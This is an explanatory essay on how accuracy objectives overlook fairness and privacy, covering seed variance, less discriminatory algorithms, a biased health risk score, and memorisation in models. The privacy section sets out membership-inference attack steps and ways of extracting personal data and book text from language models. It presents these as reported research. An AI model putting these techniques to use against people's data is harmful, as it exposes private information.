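Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Bigger models first trained on about 300 million other images showed a similar jump in variation when the photographs lost contrast.

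The evidence is mixed on whether models with similar overall scores differ in accuracy on particular groups of people. Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions from photographs varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. For one skin type, sampling noise alone would produce that much variation about 3% of the time, and for the other three the researchers tested, noise adequately explained the variation. With four tests, at least one probability that low would turn up by chance about one time in nine, and D'Amour and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

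Their tests of gender stereotypes are more convincing. They trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then gave the models sentences in which the pronoun might refer to someone named only by profession, and measured how much the pronoun's gender shifted each model's answer. The correlation between this shift and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A model's accuracy was barely related to its reliance on gender. Models adapted from the same original copy also tended to resemble one another, so a company that builds on someone else's pretrained model may inherit the effects of the random seed used to train it.

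Later work has narrowed the claim. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates a model's error on a particular test set from its true error on all data of the same kind. In standard image training, the true error varied between seeds by a standard deviation of only about 0.03 percentage points, so most of the difference between two copies on a test set is luck. This supports the idea that the copies are tied on the stated objective. The paper found two exceptions. One was test data that differed from the training data, which is where D'Amour and colleagues found their largest effects. The other was unstable training, as with the large version of BERT. D'Amour and colleagues also used that version, but the narrow range of accuracy in their pronoun test suggests that instability did not cause the spread in stereotyping.

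Seeds can also matter on ordinary tests of language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error researchers usually quote. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show how variation between seeds increases the amount of evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another.

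### Fairness that costs no accuracy

When equally accurate models differ in fairness, a firm can choose the fairer one without losing accuracy, as the lender could with its two models that each make 80 mistakes. A model that serves a firm's purposes equally well with a smaller gap between groups is called a *less discriminatory algorithm*, and a firm can be liable under American discrimination law for not adopting one.

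*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses this idea to dispute the view that fair risk scores must lead courts to release more future offenders. It argues that when a risk score such as COMPAS, which American courts use, affects groups unequally, there is almost always an equally accurate alternative that discriminates less. That may be right, but it doesn't establish how much less the alternative discriminates or whether anyone can find it.

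Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) report in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a training method they had applied earlier reduced racial disparities in loan approvals by 13% with no loss of accuracy. Several of them work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns on the issue. They recommend comparing whole families of models, such as decision trees and logistic regression, before adjusting the settings of any one of them.

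The most systematic measurements come from Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. They used public data on income, employment and mortgages, and measured the *selection gap*, the difference between the share of white people and the share of other people who received the favourable prediction. For each dataset and each of three types of model, they trained 5,000 models on each of 45 samples of 3,000 records. The highest and lowest selection gaps were often about 20 percentage points apart, whereas accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points.

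Those are the extremes of a very large number of models, and a firm that trains a few dozen should expect a much narrower range. For logistic regression on the mortgage data, the average gap was 30 points and the standard deviation 2.1. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the best of 60 models would typically have a gap of about 25 points. That reduction is worth the extra computing time, but most of the disparity remains. Real lenders also have far more than 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect models to vary less when datasets are larger.

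### When to stop searching

A firm can always train one more model, so it needs a defensible reason to stop. Hays and colleagues provide one by calculating an upper limit on what the next model is worth. The expected benefit of another model is the chance that it beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The firm knows neither number, but it can put a ceiling on each:

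- The improvement cannot be larger than the best gap so far, because the method treats a gap of zero as the best possible result.
- After *t* models from the same procedure, the chance that the next one beats them all averages at most 1/(*t* + 1). Since the firm may have had an unlucky run, the rule uses a more cautious figure, 1 − ((*t* − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1)) for *t* of at least 2, where α is the risk of error that the firm accepts.

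With α at 5%, the cautious figure is 44% after 10 models, 11% after 60 and 1% after 1,000. The guarantee holds for every *t* at once, so the firm can check after each model without weakening it.

The firm also sets a threshold, equal to the cost of training one model divided by the value the firm places on reducing the gap by one unit. It stops training models when the product of the two ceilings falls below this threshold. Suppose the best gap so far is 10 percentage points and the threshold is 1 point, so another model is worth training only if it is expected to reduce the gap by at least 1 point on average. The firm can then stop once the cautious figure drops below 10%, which happens at the 70th model.

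In the experiments, the true benefit of training another model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10. Following the rule generally meant training tens of models too many. This hardly mattered when each model cost about $0.00004 to train, but it would matter for a large model.

In practice, the firm always has to estimate each gap from limited data, which makes the guarantee less secure. The ceiling should then fail in at most 5% of searches, if the estimates behave in a certain regular way. With standard training methods, it never failed on the mortgage data, but it failed in 38% of searches with random forests (collections of decision trees) on the employment data. Hays and colleagues attribute the failures to their artificial setup, which drew repeatedly from a fixed pool of models, and expect it to fail less often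 in real searches. Even a valid guarantee covers only further retraining of the same kind, so a model with different inputs could still be better.

### What counts as less discriminatory

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show why a court or regulator cannot define a less discriminatory algorithm simply by comparing two models on the available data. For example, a rule could approve everyone in the old records who repaid their loan, and everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and have no selection gap among the new applicants, but no lender could use it. An extremely flexible model can do much the same thing less obviously, by memorising its data.

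They therefore propose counting an alternative only if one can reasonably *project* that it will be at least as accurate as the original on future data and have a significantly smaller gap. For two models of the same type, a comparison on representative data is usually enough. If a complex neural network beats a simple regression on existing data, someone has to judge whether the advantage will last, and there is no general formula for doing so.

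Laufer and colleagues also ask when an equally accurate model with no selection gap can exist. Imagine 1,000 loan applicants in two groups of 500, with 80% of one group and 70% of the other able to repay. A perfect model would approve exactly these people and have a gap of 10 percentage points. Closing the gap would take at least 50 mistakes, for example refusing 50 good borrowers from the first group. So a lender whose model already makes 50 or more mistakes per 1,000 applicants can't argue that a gap is necessary for accuracy. But constructing the alternative requires knowing in advance who will repay, so training may not be able to find it. The researchers also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, even with complete information about the population, although an efficient method can get arbitrarily close.

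### Why a gain may vanish on new people

When a firm chooses the model with the best test score from many, it is partly selecting for luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true selection gap of 10 points, and a test measures each gap with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 2 points. The lowest measured gap will typically be about 5 points, because the lowest of 100 draws tends to fall about 2.5 standard deviations below the average. If the firm deploys that model, the gap among new applicants will still be 10 points.

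The remedy is to choose the model on one set of data and measure it on another. Laufer and colleagues did this with searches over 100 models. On a large income dataset, choosing the random forest with the smallest gap reduced the gap on fresh data by about 1 point compared with the average model, and slightly improved their measure of usefulness to the firm. Choosing among logistic regressions reduced the gap by 1.7 points but lowered that measure. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, no search produced a statistically significant reduction. The chosen model had the smallest gap on fresh data between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, compared with about 1% for a model picked at random.

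### When every good model misses the same people

Sampling more models helps only if their selections differ. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines decisions in which an organisation has more qualified candidates than places. If six of ten candidates are qualified and there are five places, there are 60 ways to select four qualified people and one unqualified person. All 60 are equally useful when measured by the number of qualified people selected, but a set of equally accurate models may produce only a few of them.

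A simulated hospital programme had 250 places for 1,000 patients, of whom about 320 qualified because they would develop at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year. Four methods were used to generate equally good models. With every method, the Black patients the models selected were sicker on average than the white patients they selected. The lowest ratio of Black patients' illnesses to white patients' illnesses that each method found averaged between 1.12 and 1.19, though an equally useful selection could have had a ratio of 0.86. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients were not selected by any of the models.

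Among equally sick patients, all the good models gave Black patients systematically lower predictions. Changing the seed can't supply information that the inputs lack. Giving out some of the places by a weighted lottery barely helped, with a ratio of 1.11. The benchmark is hard to meet, though, because it selects patients by the illnesses they went on to have, which a hospital can know only in hindsight. The comparison shows that the number of places didn't force the disparity, but not that anyone could have avoided it with the data they had.

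### Telling chance from sacrifice

When a model has lost something people value, another model with an equally good score might have kept it. Retraining with new seeds is an easy way to start checking. If the retrained copies differ widely on that value and the more accurate ones do no worse on it, as in the tests of gender stereotypes, then the original model probably lost it by chance.

If every copy loses the value in the same way, a high score may depend on losing it. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, so a model that relies on the ink can score better on their photographs than one that uses only the skin. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and it is a case of competition. But identical failures can also come from a shared blind spot, as in the hospital programme.

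Designers can separate these explanations by imposing the value and retraining. They can add a constraint, remove a suspect input, collect better inputs or try another type of model. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Copies of the model relied to differing degrees on the time of day and on which tests doctors had ordered, both of which reflect hospital routine as well as the patient's health. A version trained without the time of day predicted equally well on ordinary test data, so relying on it had not improved accuracy there. If every way of removing the reliance had lowered the score, the smallest drop would have been an estimate of how much accuracy has to be given up to remove it.

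An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the designers may have looked in the wrong place. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a formal test of whether any alternative to a given model is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. The test starts from the assumption that no such alternative exists and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough, so with few records it can easily miss an alternative that does exist.

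The designers must also decide how close two scores have to be to count as equal. The lender's optimiser chose a model with 79 mistakes, split 5 and 74, over one with 80, split 40 and 40. These two models must disagree about at least 69 of the 1,000 applicants, so the difference between their totals has a standard error of at least eight mistakes. A one-mistake difference is no evidence that the lopsided model is more accurate, so the lender can treat the two as tied and choose the one with the even split.

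## Fairness left out of an accuracy objective

When no single model suits two groups equally well, an optimiser that minimises average error will favour the larger group. Designers can often fix this by giving the model more information. Other disparities arise because the objective measures the wrong quantity, and these persist even if the model predicts that quantity perfectly.

### Why average error favours the majority

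A model's overall error is the average of its error rates in the different groups, weighted by the size of each group. If group A makes up 90% of the population and group B makes up 10%, then:

overall error = 0.9 × (error in A) + 0.1 × (error in B)

One percentage point of error in group A therefore counts nine times as much as one point in group B. As Kearns and Roth point out, minorities contribute less to the overall error by definition, so a model that cannot fit both groups well will fit the majority at the minority's expense.

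Suppose a lender sees only a score *x* for each applicant, and 90% of applicants belong to group A and the rest to group B. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. Members of A repay if they score above 0.5, and members of B repay if they score above 0.3, perhaps because the score misses some of their income. The lender approves everyone above a single threshold, *t*. If *t* is between 0.3 and 0.5, the lender wrongly approves members of A who score between *t* and 0.5 and wrongly refuses members of B who score between 0.3 and *t*. The error rate is 0.5 − *t* in A and *t* − 0.3 in B, so the overall error rate is 0.42 − 0.8*t*, which falls until *t* reaches 0.5.

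| Rule | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Threshold of 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Threshold of 0.3 | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the lender makes 20 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, all of them refusals of creditworthy people in group B. It refuses two in seven of B's creditworthy applicants and none of A's. Lowering the threshold to 0.49 would correct one of these mistakes but add nine in group A, so the optimiser keeps the threshold at 0.5.

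The majority doesn't have to be large. If A made up 51% of applicants and B 49%, the best single threshold would still be 0.5, another corner solution in which all the errors fall on B. An objective that penalises large misses more heavily gives a less extreme result. If the penalty for each group were the square of the distance between the threshold and that group's own cut-off, the best threshold in the original example would be 0.48, the average of the two cut-offs weighted by group size. B's error rate would then be 18% and A's 2%.

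### What hiding group membership does

An applicant with a score of 0.4 will repay if they belong to B but not if they belong to A. A lender that sees only the score has to treat both groups alike, so any decision about people who score between 0.3 and 0.5 is wrong for one group or the other. No rule based on the score alone can bring the sum of the two error rates below 20 points. With a separate threshold for each group, the lender makes no mistakes, so the harm in this example comes entirely from hiding group membership.

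American law prohibits deliberately treating people differently because they belong to a protected group, and Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that developers often leave out race or gender for this reason. They also restate a theorem that excluding group membership strictly reduces welfare if and only if the remaining inputs are strictly *balanced*, meaning that each group has the lower error rate under the rule that is best for it. The lender's score is balanced, because a threshold of 0.5 gives error rates of 0% for A and 20% for B, and a threshold of 0.3 reverses them.

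Removing group membership from a model's inputs often fails to hide it, since other inputs can reveal it. In an example from *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026), a trained model had no access to the protected attribute but still applied different thresholds to different groups.

### A health algorithm with the wrong target

A well-known case of a wrong target is a commercial risk score that American health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Industry estimates suggest that health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had access to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, which outsiders rarely see.

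The main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to produce a score for each patient. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared each score with the patient's actual health in the following year, using diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs.

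Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

To see how this affected selection, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that a hospital would know about only afterwards, so 46.5% is more reliable as a measure of the disparity than as a prediction of what a new algorithm could achieve.

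The cause was that the algorithm predicted cost rather than illness. As a predictor of cost, it treated the groups almost equally. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs in the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other explanations, including transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own biases. Whatever the causes, an algorithm that predicted cost accurately would understate the needs of Black patients.

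Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They tested the models on patients held back from training. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
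| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, even though every model used the same inputs and predicted all three outcomes reasonably well.

Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have made it 26.9%.

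The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

### Telling a wrong target from a majority effect

The lender and the hospital need different fixes. The lender's records are correct, but its rule cannot fit both groups. The lender could add group membership or another input that separates the groups, or give more weight to errors on group B. These changes would not have helped the hospital's patients much, because even a perfect predictor of cost would have kept the disparity.

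A designer can start to distinguish a majority effect from a wrong target by comparing the groups' error rates on the recorded outcome. In a majority effect, the model predicts the minority's outcomes less well. The comparison may not reveal a wrong target, and finding one requires a separate measure of what people care about, such as laboratory results. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the same distinction and adds that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure.

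Both problems can occur together. Kearns and Roth describe models that predict crime from arrest records. If the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, arrests will overstate crime there, and a model that also fits the minority poorly will add further errors. Some disparities have neither cause and seem to arise by chance, such as the gender stereotypes in the language models that D'Amour and colleagues tested.

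### Tracing the frontier

Designers who care about both accuracy and fairness can map their options as a Pareto frontier. For the lender that sees only the score, the frontier is a straight line from 2% overall error with a 20-point gap between the groups to 10% overall error with no gap. Each point taken off the gap adds 0.4 points to the overall error. If the lender also sees group membership, the frontier shrinks to a single point with no error and no gap, so a frontier depends on the information available.

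One way to trace a frontier is to combine the two goals into one objective and solve it for many different weights on fairness. This works well when the frontier is curved. The lender's frontier is a straight line, so any weight below 0.4 on the gap leaves the threshold at 0.5, and any weight above 0.4 moves the threshold to 0.4, where the gap is zero. To reach a point in between, the lender would have to cap the gap and minimise error within the cap.

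Wilms and Heitz use a different method, which covers every possible decision rule. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which each person has some probability of success, such as repaying a loan. For a broad class of fairness measures, they prove that every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to this probability, possibly a different one for each group. The frontier can then be found by search:

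1. Estimate how the probabilities of success are distributed within each group.
2. Try every combination of thresholds on a fine grid, and calculate the decision-maker's benefit and the fairness score for each.
3. Discard any combination that another one matches or beats on both measures and beats on at least one.

In an artificial example with two groups, they tested about four million combinations. The result is an outer limit that no training method can exceed, though reaching it may require using group membership in ways that the law prohibits. Under some fairness measures, the best rule for a group accepts people *below* a threshold and so prefers those less likely to succeed. A rule can therefore lie on the frontier between groups and still be unfair to individuals within one of them.

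Real frontiers are usually curved. In *Balancing Competing Objectives for Welfare-Aware Machine Learning with Imperfect Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues measured the frontier between engagement and quality for 39,817 YouTube videos. They based engagement on the number of views, and quality on the estimated probability that a video did not promote a debunked conspiracy theory. They gave quality a weight between 0 and 1 and recommended a video if the weighted sum of its two scores was above zero.

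Starting from the policy with the highest engagement, a 1.0% increase in average quality reduced total engagement by only 0.1%. At a quality weight of 0.8, a further 0.9% increase reduced engagement by 6.5%, roughly 70 times the loss per unit of quality. These figures describe a trade-off between quality and engagement, so they cannot be applied to fairness and accuracy. The quality scores were also predictions. The curve had a similar shape on 541 videos that people had labelled by hand, but the quality model had been trained on those same videos. The curve does show how much a system that ignores a value completely can sometimes improve on it by giving up very little of its original objective.

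### When closing the gap hurts both groups

A smaller gap between groups' errors does not always help the group that was worse off. Liu and Molinari's definition of the frontier counts this gap separately from each group's error, so a rule with higher errors for everyone can stay on the frontier just because its gap is smaller.

*Algorithm Design* (2021) proves that the inputs determine whether narrowing the gap in error rates between two groups, A and B, can make both worse off. If the inputs are balanced, this cannot happen when moving between rules on the fairness-accuracy frontier. It can happen if the inputs are skewed, meaning that even the best rule for B gives A the lower error rate. Suppose the best rule for B has error rates of 10% for A and 20% for B, and the rule with the smallest gap has rates of 24% and 25%. Switching to the fairer rule would cut the gap from ten percentage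 points to one, but it would raise the error rate for both groups. Collecting inputs that better predict B's outcomes would help B directly.

Small groups may also have too little data. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies designers who must estimate a shared model from limited samples, and finds that each group's sample size affects how well the designers can achieve their preferred trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

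### Is the trade-off real?

If an optimiser has found the most accurate model available, any fairer model is at best equally accurate, and usually less so. This trade-off applies only to a model that is already on the frontier. As the previous section described, different seeds and model types can produce equally accurate models near the maximum, and many systems in use are far less accurate than the best available model.

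Property taxes are a large example. American counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value, and Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, compared these estimates with the prices from 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023. In 98% of counties, the estimates were regressive, so owners of cheaper homes paid a larger share of their home's value in tax. The main reason is that assessors have little information, which pulls their estimates towards the average. If an assessor values a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, a 1% tax takes 1.5% of the first home's value and 0.9% of the second's. Better information would correct both errors, making the tax more accurate and fairer.

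Smith and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first built a simple model for each of 2,059 counties using three facts about each property, then a second model using up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. Because such simple models leave a lot of room for improvement, they also started from the counties' existing estimates and added census data about each neighbourhood. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, with both improving in 229 and a trade-off in nine.

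The census data did not clearly change both measures in the other 85% of counties, so this reform does not work everywhere. Whether accuracy and fairness conflict also depends on how fairness is measured. A perfectly accurate assessment makes the tax perfectly proportional, and therefore fair by that measure. But if a lender measures fairness by the gap in selection rates between groups, and the groups repay at different rates, perfectly accurate decisions still leave a gap.

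Property tax assessments can become more accurate while becoming less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal may correct a mistake, but if most corrections go to expensive homes, the tax becomes more regressive.

The health algorithm could also have been made fairer without becoming less accurate. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, using data on 48,784 patients. They measured accuracy by the average number of chronic illnesses among the selected patients of each race, and unfairness by the difference between the two averages. They trained an alternative algorithm on half the records and compared it with the original on the other half. They repeated this with seven random splits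 so that the result would not depend on a single split.

The alternative was more accurate for each group and fairer. The median p-value was 0.0001, very strong evidence against the hypothesis that no such improvement was possible. The researchers also found that large gains in fairness were possible without losing accuracy, but they could not establish that large gains in accuracy were possible without losing fairness. A hospital that defended the disparity as necessary for finding the sickest patients would therefore have had a weak case.

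### Accuracy measured on biased labels

The size and direction of the trade-off depend on whether the recorded outcomes are correct. In the two-group example, biased records might wrongly list members of B who score between 0.3 and 0.5 as defaulters, when they would repay. A threshold of 0.5 for everyone would then appear perfect, while the rule that is actually perfect, with a threshold of 0.3 for B, would appear to misclassify 20% of B, or 2% of all applicants. An analyst would report that fairness lowers accuracy by two percentage points, when it actually raises accuracy by two points.

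The hospital data show this reversal in practice. Replacing the cost model with the illness model lowers the selected patients' share of all costs from 16.5% to 12.1%, which looks like a loss if the goal is to predict cost, but it raises their share of active chronic conditions from 10.5% to 14.8%. Part of the apparent loss from making the selection fairer therefore came from no longer predicting the wrong thing. A hospital that does want to reduce spending still faces a trade-off, because cost is then part of its goal.

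This argument requires evidence about how the records are wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the costs with blood tests and diagnoses. Without such an independent measure, anyone could dismiss an unwelcome accuracy figure by calling the labels biased.

A related difficulty is that some outcomes are missing, such as those of applicants a lender refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that some conclusions can still be drawn without them. If the available records are enough to prove that a yes-or-no rule is not on the frontier, the paper's method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. Otherwise, the lender has to make assumptions about the people it refused, or approve some of them and observe their outcomes.

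## Privacy left out of an accuracy objective

An accuracy objective gives no weight to the privacy of the people whose records were used in training. A lender's model could make very few mistakes and still let an outsider work out who had borrowed from the lender. Training can favour this outcome, because memorising individual records often makes a model more accurate. Designers can limit what a model reveals about any one record, but doing so reduces accuracy, mainly on rare facts and small groups.

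### How a model gives away its records

Training adjusts a model until its predictions match the records it learns from. Learning a common pattern is enough to match the records that follow it, but the model may have to memorise unusual records.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) measures how much a record is memorised by comparing models trained with and without it. If 95% of models trained with a borrower's record correctly predict whether that person repaid, but only 10% of those trained without it do, the memorisation score is the difference, 0.85.

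*Membership inference* is an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who finds a neighbour's record among them learns the diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed how an outsider can do this just by sending queries to a model and reading its answers:

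1. Train several "shadow models" that imitate the target, using similar data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on.
2. Record how confident each shadow model is about records it trained on and about records it did not.
3. Train a further model to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
4. Query the target about the person of interest, and give its answer to this attack model.

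Against models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% for Google's machine-learning service and 74% for Amazon's. Guessing would be right half the time. The attack was over 70% accurate on Texas hospital records.

Language models are harder targets because they are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained thousands of models to attack others with up to a billion parameters. They scored each attack by the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. No attack reached 0.7 when the target was trained on its data once, as is common in large training runs. For one small model, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the researchers halved the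 data and trained on it twice.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner test on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They arranged 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chose one from each pair at random, and repeated one stage of the model's training with the chosen documents inserted. They then compared the new model with the original, which had not been trained on those documents, giving them a better comparison than any real attacker would have.

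Even so, their main attack caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had been trained on once, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. A refined version with separate thresholds for each type of document caught 31.4%. If 1 in 100 candidate documents were in the training data, about three-quarters of the documents the refined attack flagged would still be false positives.

Repetition makes detection easier, and the attack identified most scientific papers once the model had been trained on them between four and eight times. Evidence also builds up across documents, so someone with 13 matched pairs could detect training on the whole collection 80% of the time. Training on a prolific writer's work is therefore easier to detect than training on a single post.

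### Getting the text back out

*Data extraction* goes further than membership inference by making a model reproduce its training data. The simplest method is to give the model the words that came before a private detail and see whether it completes the detail. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tried this with 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest Pythia model reproduced 2.7%. Models also memorised more as training went on, so increasing model size and training for longer, two of the usual ways to improve a model's predictions, also made it leak more.

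An attacker can extract email addresses from a model without knowing the words that preceded them in the training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gave the model GPT-J-6B a blank email header 5,000 times. Its replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron company emails in its training data. The researchers had to check each address against those emails, because a model asked for an address will almost always produce something that looks like one.

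Longer passages need a similar check, because a good model can sometimes predict how a sentence ends without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. It correctly produced the next ten tokens (words or parts of words) for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, but also for about 1.84% of unseen passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so prediction could explain only about 5% of the matches.

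Averages like these hide large differences between texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* book so thoroughly that the book's opening words were enough to extract nearly the whole text.

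A model can also store text that is impractical to extract. The 2026 study found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker making 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model has not stored a text.

Later training can make a model reveal more of the private data it has memorised. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, rewarded models for answering factual questions that involved no personal information. Afterwards, the models revealed more of the email addresses they had memorised. Their reasoning ability and refusal rate stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change.

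### Why accuracy can require memorisation

Feldman argues that on data with many rare cases, a learner often cannot get close to the best possible accuracy without memorisation, so memorisation is not just a flaw of current training methods.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 X-rays, one of which looks like nothing else in the data. It may show a condition that affects one patient in 10,000. If so, the condition will probably appear again, and memorising the diagnosis will help. Or the image may be an anomaly that never recurs, in which case memorising it won't reduce accuracy. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise any such image.

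One such record hardly matters, but there may be a great many of them. Feldman proves that each one-off example a learner fails to fit adds to its expected error by an amount called τ₁, which is the average true frequency of a type that appears exactly once in the data. He calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples:

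- About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type.
- A type seen once has an average true frequency of about 0.47 in 50,000.
- If there are ten possible labels, a learner that guesses instead of memorising gets 90% of these examples wrong.

Multiplying 0.17 by 0.47 by 0.9 gives an extra error of about 7 percentage points, when the best possible learner would have an error rate of about 15%.

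Under these assumptions, maximising accuracy works against privacy rather than merely ignoring it. Some of the accuracy comes from memorising, so retraining with a new random seed won't produce an equally accurate model that memorises nothing. The records at risk also tend to belong to unusual people, who may be the easiest to identify.

The argument depends on the data having many types that are rare but not negligible. If no type has a frequency near 1/n, where n is the size of the dataset, a model can avoid memorising with almost no loss of accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. The theorem also covers only labels, such as a diagnosis, not the verbatim text that language models reproduce. Similar reasoning may still apply to such text.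 A phone number that appears once is useless for predicting other text, but a learner may be unable to distinguish it from a rare fact that will come up again. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps models handle new combinations of rare features.

### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the models trained on a given image with those trained without it. This let them estimate memorisation without leaving out each image in turn and retraining, which a direct measurement would have required.

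On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. These included mislabelled and unusual pictures, but removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when the same number of images were removed at random.

The theory also predicts that a memorised image helps with a few test images that resemble it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the researchers found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image noticeably improved accuracy on one test image. The pairs involved 888 test images, and 774 of these depended on a single training image. Training without the helpful images reduced overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

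Some of this benefit is an artefact, because the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which inflate the measured accuracy of a model that memorises. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated photographs. The researchers found only 35 pairs in MNIST, a large set of handwritten digits with little variety. This also fits the theory, since such data have few rare types.

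### A limit on what one record can change

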